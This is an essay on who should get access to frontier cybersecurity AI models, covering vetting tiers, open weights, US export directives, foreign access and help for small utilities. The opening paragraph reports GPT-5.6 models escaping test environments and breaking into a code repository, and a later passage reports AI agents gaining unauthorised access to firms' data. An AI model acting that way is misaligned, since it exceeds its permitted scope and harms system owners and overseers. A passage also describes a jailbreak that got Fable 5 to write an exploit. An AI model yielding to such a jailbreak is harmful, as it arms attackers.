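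Identity checks also don't stop a model from going beyond its instructions. The Vanguard USA reports that in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 models escaped from OpenAI's internal test environments and broke into part of a major online code repository while OpenAI itself was the user. The company says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident. In a test where the model could exploit a service outside its permitted scope, GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone 99.93% of the time, and 100% of the time when it also had safety instructions. Those are good results, but a failure rate of 0.07% would still produce regular incidents if thousands of users ran the model many times a day without such instructions.

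The best argument for wide access to the lower tier is that a failed identity check does limited damage there, since Blue still refuses most of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. But this is only partly reassuring, because Justicz found his Ubuntu flaw with Blue. And because the argument depends on those refusals, OpenAI can't make Blue much more useful without relying more heavily on the identity check. Justicz has the impression that the company recently "nerfed" Blue instead, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities.

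### Access without a gate

The complaint about refusals is well founded. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Vetting did not always solve the problem. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to approved users, completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test, and security researchers complained about it. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that its successor took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of on-and-off attempts. He is a customer quoted in OpenAI's announcement, and some of the improvement may come from greater skill, but he does say that unnecessary refusals slow his researchers down.

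Criminals can avoid these refusals by using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Fernholz reports that unnamed cybersecurity professionals feel they have "one hand tied" if they can't use the best technology while attackers use models like these. The Vanguard USA links the complaint to the limits on Daybreak Blue, which is a stronger claim than Fernholz makes. Justicz, the critic Fernholz does name, wrote that he could only imagine what people might do with "less neutered models". But he was objecting to how little Blue allows, and someone can hold that view while accepting identity checks.

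A broader case for openness came out of a 2024 meeting that Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics and Mozilla hosted for 45 researchers, engineers and policy leaders. According to the resulting agenda, as summarised in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025), open model weights, tools and governance can make AI safer through scrutiny, decentralisation and cultural diversity. Openness also has practical advantages for defenders. A hospital could run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential code to anyone, and no company could later withdraw the model or make it less useful.

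Computer security also has a long tradition of openness. Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits, has been available since 2003. Intruders use it, but it is also a standard tool for people who test defences, and few of them would want it banned. Researchers have also found that publishing a flaw can force a slow vendor to fix it.

I think these precedents carry over only in part.

A published exploit targets one flaw and loses most of its value once people install the patch, while a capable model can keep finding new flaws. Even if attackers will get the capability anyway, releasing today's best model would give it to them a year earlier if open-weight models are a year behind. The trouble with refusals is as much a reason to improve checks as to remove them, since a researcher with Red access already gets 95% of advanced requests completed.

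The most serious objection is that nobody can recall an open release. OpenAI published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and Weedon notes that it gave up the ability to enforce safeguards or revoke access if harms emerged. Before the release, the company tried to estimate the worst case. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming Challenge for New Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers trained the models to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The resulting models were still weaker than o3, an existing OpenAI model that the company rated below High.

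That is a reasonable way to decide, and it supported releasing gpt-oss. It would not support releasing GPT-5.4, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, let alone GPT-6 Cyber. Such an estimate can also go out of date. OpenAI said in April 2026 that people were getting increasingly strong results from existing models by building better software around them and using more computing power. If a model on OpenAI's own computers turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its limits or cut off users. It can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. A developer that waits can still release the same model later, when defenders have installed more of the patches.

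## Governments as gatekeepers, and the countries left out

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how many defenders should get their strongest models, but under both plans a private company decides who gets them. The Decoder reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was deeply concerned that technology companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks.

A government has some advantages as a gatekeeper. Its spies may know which power companies a foreign hacking group has broken into, and it can't always share that with a developer. Voters can remove a government that protects the wrong people, but they have no such power over Anthropic. A government can also bind every developer at once. If only one company holds a model back, a competitor may sell something similar to anyone, including a hostile state. Most countries stop their firms from selling missile parts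 to enemies, and it seems reasonable to apply the same rule to a model that breaks into computer networks.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is fair, transparent and set out in law.

The United States adopted a mild version of state control in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The NSA's director uses classified tests to help decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then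 let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and according to the order, nothing in the section creating this arrangement authorises the government to require a licence for releasing a model.

### From the April refusal to the June directive

Officials had started influencing the list well before the order. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies. The NSA already had access. Officials were concerned about security, and also that new users might reduce the government's own access to the model because Anthropic seemed to have less computing capacity than its competitors.

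The worry about capacity has little to do with the case for state control. If the government keeps a water company off the list so that its own agencies don't have to wait, it is acting as a large customer. That may still be the right decision, since an intelligence agency could do more with the capacity than the seventieth company on the list. But an official who uses the model and decides who else may use it has a conflict of interest. The refusal lasted only a few weeks, until Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June.

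The White House abruptly postponed a draft nearly identical to the executive order Trump later signed, in late May, after inviting the heads of AI companies to a signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models worldwide. Its other models kept working.

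The reason the government gave in its letter differs somewhat from the one suggested by the events before it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. But a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, prompted the directive. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* adds that unauthorised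 people had reportedly gained access to restricted models.

Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak exposed no special capability. When it repeated the work with weaker models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7), they found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the company improved them.

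A cautious official could reply that the next jailbreak might be worse, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. But the same is probably true of every developer's models, and Anthropic said that applying the standard to all of them would essentially halt new releases. The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5. Vetted partners already had that model with fewer safeguards, so they had much less need for a jailbreak.

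### How access returned

Access to Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on a list called Annex A and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. According to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them in the Fortune 500. All were American, and Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that it was unclear which ones the government had picked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

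On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

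For four days, a cabinet secretary controlled the list of who could use Mythos 5. The episode is a fair test of whether governments are more accountable than companies, and the result is not encouraging. Critics had complained in April that Anthropic chose its partners without publishing any criteria, and Annex A had no published criteria either. Voters can punish the administration for such a decision only if they know about it, and the directive was secret until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, members of Congress had to ask in a letter which laws the department was relying on and what evidence it had of a military threat (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

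The legal basis was uncertain too. According to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, the letter cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of certain countries. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation covers a defined set of countries, while the directive applied to Australians and Canadians as much as to Russians.

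The essay's larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Under US rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to the foreigner's home country. But people who use Fable see only its answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department could argue that access is almost as good as the technology itself, because a rival can train a copy of the model on enough of its answers. However, the department exempts compiled programs from this rule, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from them. A company made this argument, among others, when it sued the government on 23 June, a week before Lutnick gave up the controls.

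I think the speed of the reversal matters more than the legal details. On 2 June the president presented a voluntary scheme and said it gave no power to demand licences. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary demanded a licence under a different law. A hospital or foreign ministry planning around access to Mythos could have read the executive order closely and still had no warning.

### The rules in December 2026

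The June licence requirement did not apply to the next models. In November, access to Mythos 5.2 depended on Anthropic's own verification tiers, as The Tech Portal describes, and foreign firms could apply.

The government kept considerable influence without a formal veto. Anthropic promised it early access to new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for its own tests. On 30 June, with the licence requirement gone, the company was still coordinating with officials about when its foreign Glasswing partners could regain access to Mythos 5. A developer that went through the events of June 2026 will probably ask the government before giving a foreign ministry access, even if it isn't required to.

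*Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that verified security teams in the US public sector can now use Mythos 5.2 on a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, including work covered by US arms export rules. Booz Allen, a government contractor, said one of its analysts had used the earlier Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in 12 days. Reviews of that size used to take a larger team several months.

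The one new binding rule concerns computer chips. Chinese companies could not easily buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence for chips they know are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took effect four days later.

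The rule shows the government treating a remote service as something it can control, although the rule does not restrict access to Mythos or any other particular model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the customer received no goods, software or technology. That reasoning was close to the best argument against the June directive.

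### A gatekeeper that also attacks

A government that gets a model for defence can also use it to break into other countries' systems. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* cites a Financial Times report of 4 June that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos for "offensive cyber operations" and had placed engineers inside the agency. A spy agency with such a model probably would not use it only for patching.

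Offensive use matters to outsiders because a government that wants to exploit a flaw may keep it secret instead of getting it fixed. Suppose the NSA uses Mythos to find a way into a router that governments all over the world have installed. If it tells the manufacturer, everyone who installs the patch is safer, including America's enemies. If it says nothing, it can read those enemies' traffic, but every other owner of the router stays exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The NSA's exploit could also leak. The WannaCry attack of 2017 spread with a stolen and published exploit that is generally attributed to the NSA.

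The executive order gives the NSA a role in several of these decisions. Its director decides which models the scheme covers. The order also directs the Treasury to consult the agency when setting up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. The government may get access to a new model up to 30 days before the companies whose software the model can break. These arrangements don't prove that the NSA will keep flaws secret for its own use, since the order provides for limits on how officials use a model during that period and the agency also has a defensive job. But a foreign government has no way to check whether the NSA is disclosing the flaws it finds.

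Even within the American government, agencies differ in their access to AI models and their views of Anthropic. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on 24 June that the new restrictions had cut off parts of the NSA. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, while other officials wanted more of its models.

### Who got access abroad

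Britain was the first foreign country to get access, as far as public reports show. Its AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos Preview in April, also helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June release. The Decoder attributes this access to preparation. The institute had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and experience from at least 16 earlier model tests, so it could offer Anthropic useful work in return. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay and slow hiring made it hard to recruit people with the same skills.

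Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the EU's AI Act, said that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market, which would have triggered binding obligations. A developer that restricts its model may therefore also avoid some of the oversight that a public release would bring. But EU guidelines treat a model used only internally as being on the market if it is essential to a product sold in Europe.

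In May, according to Semafor, Anthropic denied European regulators access to Mythos, while OpenAI said it would let the EU use its latest model. ENISA and NATO reportedly joined Glasswing in June. OpenAI now supplies its security models to ENISA and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. ENISA has found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the suppliers have published fixes for all four. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, which suggests it is doing more than running trials.

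Having two suppliers evidently helped Europe when one of them refused access. It would help much less if the US government restricted access, because both suppliers are American. Both companies' newest models were under government restrictions on the same day in June.

Japan seems to have got access through diplomacy. According to Semafor, three Japanese banks reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury Secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing doesn't prove that the meeting led to the access, and the terms are not public. Banks in countries without similar high-level contact with the US may not know how to apply.

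Australia's experience was the most abrupt. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that the country's security agencies and infrastructure defenders received Mythos Preview only two weeks before the June directive. It says they lost access, though this is not quite clear, because the directive named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Australians, Britons and Canadians could not use the two newest models, although their countries share intelligence with the United States and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance.

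In Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan says the administration was wrong to withhold the technology from partners such as Australia. In June, iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* had reported a related complaint from security leaders that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage. If the directive also weakened allies who help catch Chinese hackers, it worked against its own aim of weakening those hackers.

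A large but much poorer country such as India can take precautions without access to Mythos, but may hesitate to use the model widely once it has access. In April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told banks to prepare for attacks using Mythos, hire the best security staff available and organise a joint response. These precautions are sensible, but a bank can't learn from them where its own software is weak. CERT-In, the national agency for computer emergencies, has since received the model, The Indian Express reports. It is running only small experiments, because officials do not want to send large amounts of sensitive government data to a model on somebody else's servers. They had recent reason to worry, because CERT-In had disclosed that AI agents, which the newspaper identified as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' data.

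CERT-In can at least choose how much to use the model, which most governments cannot do. Anthropic's June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 of the world's nearly 200 countries. India could point to its software industry and to an agency whose staff can run the experiments. The government of a small, poor country usually has neither to offer a developer.

### Dependence and leverage

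The countries left out face risks from depending on access as well as from being denied it. Phil Laufenberg, the chief AI officer of La Trobe University in Melbourne, warned after the June directive that any process relying on a model someone else can revoke would break without notice. He said he could easily imagine a government using that power against an adversary. A country that has reorganised its cyber defence around Mythos, and let its older tools and skills decline, could be worse off after losing the model than if it had never had it.

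The usual proposal is to build national models. The French company Mistral was in talks with European banks in May about a security model similar to Mythos, according to Semafor. But few countries have a company like Mistral, and a weaker national model would leave its users at a disadvantage against attackers with a better one. Countries that build their own models also tend to depend on American chips. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

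Cooperation is a cheaper option. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers, countries with some influence but no dominant position, are stronger when they work together. They could pool testers so that a small state benefits from Britain's institute, or bargain jointly for guaranteed access, much as countries have tried to agree in advance on sharing vaccines. A developer can ignore one medium-sized regulator more easily than twenty that control access to a large market.

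The more serious charge is that exclusive access gives its holder power over everyone else. If only one government had a model of this kind, it could find flaws in the software that other countries' banks and ministries run, and decide which ones to have repaired. It could offer access in exchange for a trade concession, or threaten to withdraw it during a dispute. It would not need to carry out the threat, because a finance ministry that has seen Australia's experience would take the possibility into account. No public evidence shows that Washington has traded access to Mythos for concessions, but the Japanese banks and Annex A show that access can depend on a country's relations with the United States.

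The standard objection to wider sharing is that it would arm more attackers. Nearly every government that wants Mythos to protect its power grid also has an intelligence service that would like to break into another country's. If twenty governments had the model, they would have less leverage over one another than a single government with sole access has over the other nineteen, but there would be twenty places where someone could misuse it, steal it or pass it to a friendly hacking group. David Wroe, of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, wants Australia to be first in line for access but understands why the United States is careful about who gets it. Homeland Security News Wire argues, by contrast, that defenders gain so much from these tools that as many as possible should have them, even if some attackers get them too. Which side is right depends partly on how soon attackers will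 have an equal model anyway, since keeping this one from Australia achieves little if they are only months away.

Structured access makes sharing safer, but it leaves the developer in control of the model, which is what concerns CERT-In and Laufenberg. Handing over the weights would end dependence on the developer, but it would also remove the safeguards.

A partial solution is to share what the model finds. The US government could have American teams scan software that matters to Indian banks and send the results privately to its maintainers, without giving anyone in India an exploit-writing tool. This would protect people with little added risk of attack. But the Americans would decide which software to scan, and the Indian banks would have to trust them to report everything they found.

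## The case for putting the least protected defenders first

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, think access to a model like Mythos is only part of what defenders need. Companies and governments disagree about who should have access, but most of them treat it as the main goal. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that restricting a model gives defenders time, and that the value of that time depends on what they do with it. They worry most about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which can do little to protect themselves.

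They compare the time gained to what other researchers call an adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability and its wide availability. This period can help even people who never use the model. A water utility without access to Mythos can use those months to replace an old controller or find out which of its machines can be reached from the internet. If it does neither, it will be just as vulnerable when the buffer ends, except for any repairs it receives from others.

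Ee and Kraprayoon give China's handling of Covid-19 as an example of a wasted buffer. Lockdowns kept the virus out of most of the country for about two years, but the Chinese vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed. The comparison fits a small hospital that has changed nothing since April 2026 better than it fits Glasswing's members, who have been fixing software.

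In 2025 Ee and Kraprayoon helped coin the term differential access, which means shaping access to AI to widen the gap between what defenders and attackers can do. The strategy has three approaches, and the choice among them depends on how dangerous a capability is. Developers promote access to lower-risk capabilities, for instance by releasing them openly or subsidising defenders who adopt them. They manage access to riskier ones by vetting users and favouring those whose work protects others. They deny access by default to the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Even then, a few defenders may use the model, or the developer may run it for them.

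Glasswing closely resembles a 2025 proposal by Ee and Kraprayoon for small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing launch partners. Ee and Kraprayoon complain that Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on managing access, and that neither has a concrete plan for turning that access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

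### How small organisations escaped attack

Many organisations with poor security have never suffered a serious attack. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that this was mostly because nobody bothered to attack them. They cite a British government survey in which only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year. A company that has avoided serious attacks despite poor security has little reason to spend more on it, especially since its customers suffer much of the harm if someone steals their data.

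Before AI, an attack needed a skilled person to choose the target, adapt the exploit and find a way through an unfamiliar network. Such people were scarce, and many of them had well-paid legal jobs. Suppose breaking into a small clinic takes $20,000 worth of a skilled person's time and brings in $5,000 on average. A criminal who wants money will leave the clinic alone. If an AI system can do the same work for $500, the clinic becomes worth attacking, although nothing about it has changed.

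Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let people with no training attempt attacks, and to make it harder for investigators to identify culprits by their working hours or reused tools. They expect more people to risk an attack as a result.

Debates about whether AI favours attack or defence can miss this problem. Murphy and Stone discuss a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that when both sides invest more, attackers tend to gain at first and defenders later. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the same independent probability p of finding any one of them. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × p × (1 − p). That is 9 flaws when p is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and 9 again when it is 90%. But if a trailing-edge organisation doesn't keep up, and still finds only 10% of its flaws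 when attackers find 90%, attackers can use 81 on average.

The economic argument is incomplete, because cheaper break-ins don't increase how much money the clinic has, and the attacker still has to find a way to get it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom. A return that small is discouraging for a criminal, but WannaCry also shows how much damage an unprofitable attack can do.

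Another objection is that criminals hold back to avoid provoking a government. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to coordinate when more people can attack, and that attackers can't predict the damage they will do. The alleged attackers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said in 2021 that they had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

Small utilities can no longer count on being overlooked. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that intruders had breached more than 100 American water utilities and that officials suspected Iran. However, these attacks are weak evidence about the effect of cheap AI labour, because a government with a political motive may attack a water utility whether or not the attack is profitable.

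### Why a login is not enough

Most small water utilities would have no one to use the strongest model if they were given access. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), 91% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve fewer than 10,000 people. Most have no head of information security, no team watching the network and no budget to hire either. They lack what Ee and Kraprayoon call the complements of model access: talent, funding and the institutional capacity to supervise a new tool.

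The least protected defenders often need basic information first. A journalist who covers the sector told Scientific American that utilities often don't know which devices they are running. A utility can't have a model check a controller it doesn't know it has. Even if the model finds a real flaw, somebody has to judge whether the flaw matters at that plant and what fixing it might break.

Testing patches is another difficulty. Even a large security company can release a faulty update, as CrowdStrike did in 2024, disrupting airports around the world. A software firm can first try a patch on a spare copy of its system, but a hospital may have only the machines its patients are using, and it can't safely experiment on those, however good the model's advice is.

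Staff and money are also not much use without the authority to change old equipment. The credit agency Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits when it learned in March 2017 of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. Its staff patched other applications within days but missed one in an old part of the system. Intruders used it to take records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax didn't notice them for 76 days.

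Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its systems. The company had done neither, and it had split responsibility for security between two executives whose teams communicated badly. Access to Mythos would not have solved these problems. A better tool for finding flaws might only have found one that Equifax already knew about, unless somebody had run the tool on the forgotten application.

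### From a model to a working tool

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to supply the complements through a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. Their programme would have three steps, which they call triage, translation and distribution.

Triage means choosing whom to help first. They would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and consider how much harm losing each service would do and how long it would take to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes may be back in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. They would also prioritise software and security devices that many sectors share. Their list therefore puts the weakest defenders first less strictly than their criticism of Glasswing might suggest.

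Translation means turning a model into a tool that fits a particular workplace. National laboratories would provide digital twins, which are software copies of the control systems that run physical equipment, so that engineers could test a tool without endangering a real plant. Operators would report problems, developers would improve the tool, and people would keep control of important decisions until the tool had proved reliable. Security companies have little reason to build such tools on their own, because small utilities are scattered and have little money. Governments could pay for the work directly or promise to buy tools that meet a set standard.

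Distribution means getting the tools installed and used. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest sending engineers to work alongside the operators, as the software company Palantir does with its military customers. They also like the idea of a national service scheme that would train people and steer them towards organisations that can't offer competitive salaries.

Ee and Kraprayoon say that training skilled staff could take years, and that open-weight models have trailed the best ones by about eight months. A programme that begins when a dangerous model appears would probably finish too late for that model, though it could still help against later ones. Simple tools and visiting engineers could arrive much sooner than newly trained hospital security staff.

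### What has been tried

The largest commitment so far is the $1 billion in subsidised access that OpenAI promised on 3 September. The company aims to have users consume it within six months, according to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI is giving priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. The following week, it said it would also approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price.

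OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. After the attacks on water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. By its account, teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed that they worked while the water systems kept running. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

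The new scheme also has a pilot that pairs access with guided training and hands-on help. OpenAI runs it with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, including hospitals and schools. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the first group.

The billion dollars is credit for OpenAI's own products, so a utility can't use it to buy a new controller or pay someone to watch the network at night. How much will go on training is also unclear, because one passage of the announcement includes training and technical support in the total, while another describes the whole sum as subsidised access. Small utilities also write little of their own software, so they may struggle to spend much of the credit on having a model review it.

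Public reports give no total for recipients or repairs under the scheme. The 2,000 organisations that OpenAI mentioned in September were already using Daybreak, and they included security companies and law enforcement agencies. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that submitting the form does not guarantee funding or access to a model.

ARPA-H, an American government agency that funds health research, is spending more than $40 million through its UPGRADE programme on tools that automatically find and patch flaws in hospital systems. The programme brings together equipment manufacturers, security experts and hospital IT staff, and one team is building digital twins on the scale of a whole hospital. The twins would ease the problem of testing patches, and involving the manufacturers should help with devices that hospitals can't alter on their own. Ee and Kraprayoon recommend the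 same approach for ports and water utilities, although they cite no results from it yet.

Other schemes don't require the utility to run a model. *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) describes one by DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. The scheme pays security firms to monitor water utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, at no cost to the utilities. The resulting Water Watch Center opened in August. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 water systems had contacted the centre by 23 November. About 45,000 community systems are small enough to qualify, so roughly one in 450 had made contact.

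In October the consulting firm Accenture, the security company Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, together committed $10 million to help up to 500 utilities. If all 500 take part, that averages $20,000 each for equipment, software, installation and training. The $10 million is 1% of what OpenAI promised, but it pays for several things that OpenAI's credits don't. The federal government is also running a water-security pilot in Texas. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that lessons from the pilot will inform a possible expansion to other states and rural communities.

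### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

Helping one utility at a time is expensive. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, enough to help 60 utilities at $20,000 each. Any resulting repairs could protect everyone who runs Linux, including many small utilities that will never hear of OpenAI's scheme. HSToday's *Water Watch Center Launched to Defend Utilities Against Foreign Hacks* says that DEF CON Franklin's volunteers strengthened individual utilities but showed how hard it would be to do the same for 150,000 water and wastewater utilities.

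This argument is strong where repairs install automatically, but much weaker for a pump controller whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates or whose owner doesn't know a patch exists. Much of the oldest equipment never receives the repair, so spending another million dollars to find flaws in shared software would do little to protect it.

Many break-ins involve no software flaw. The intruders at Colonial Pipeline entered through a remote-access account that required only a password, so no improvement to Linux would have kept them out. DEF CON Franklin's volunteers helped utilities add a second login step, which is cheap and doesn't require a frontier model. Where a site lacks basic protections like this, a day of an engineer's time may well help more than a large allowance of credits.

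There is therefore a stronger case for sending the least protected defenders people and equipment than for giving each of them the model. An attacker could easily steal a Mythos account from a small utility with weak passwords. Under differential access, developers would give advanced capabilities only to organisations that can secure them, and would help weaker ones through their equipment makers and security suppliers. One monitoring firm can use a model for hundreds of utilities, but someone still has to pay the firm and visit the sites where equipment needs changing.

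## Public-goods theory and protection without access

A water utility that runs Linux can benefit from a Linux patch without using Mythos, the model that found the flaw. Many people can use either the model or the patch at the same time without using it up. But Anthropic can refuse someone access to Mythos, while the Linux maintainers publish their patches for anyone to install. Economists would therefore call access to Mythos a club good, which non-members can't use, and a published patch something close to a public good, which nobody can be prevented from using.

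The economist James Buchanan set out the theory of clubs in 1965. In a club such as a shared swimming pool, each new member lowers the cost to the others but makes the pool more crowded. The club should stop growing when the extra crowding outweighs the saving. The theory partly fits Mythos, because Anthropic has limited computing capacity and the White House worried that new users would slow down its own agencies. But a swimming pool has little effect on outsiders, while a Glasswing member can protect them by repairing code they run or endanger them by letting somebody steal its account. If members chose the size of the club to suit themselves, they would ignore both effects, so the club could end up too small or too large for everyone else.

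A patch is close to a public good but not fully one, because some manufacturers reserve updates for customers with a support contract and because it protects only those who install it. Other products of access are further from being public goods. Like contract-only updates, the detection rules that a security company sells are a club good, and repairs to a bank's own code don't reach outsiders at all. How much outsiders gain therefore depends on what insiders produce with their access.

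### Who does the work when everyone benefits

People tend to produce too little of a public good because they can free ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving the work to others. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) shows that the extent of this problem in computer security depends on how people's efforts combine. He uses three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished in 1983.

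Suppose two organisations depend on the same system. Organisation 1 puts in effort x₁ at a cost of c₁ per unit, and a secure system is worth v₁ to it. The corresponding values for organisation 2 are x₂, c₂ and v₂. The probability that the system stays secure is P(F), where F is their combined effort. Each organisation chooses its own effort to make v × P(F) − c × x as large as possible. The three cases differ only in the formula for F.

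| Case | Combined effort F | Who determines security | Example in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ | The organisation with the most to gain per unit of cost | Searching a large program for many different flaws |
| Weakest link | the smaller of x₁ and x₂ | The organisation with the least to gain per unit of cost | Keeping intruders out of connected networks |
| Best shot | the larger of x₁ and x₂ | The organisation with the most to gain per unit of cost | Finding one particular flaw in shared code |

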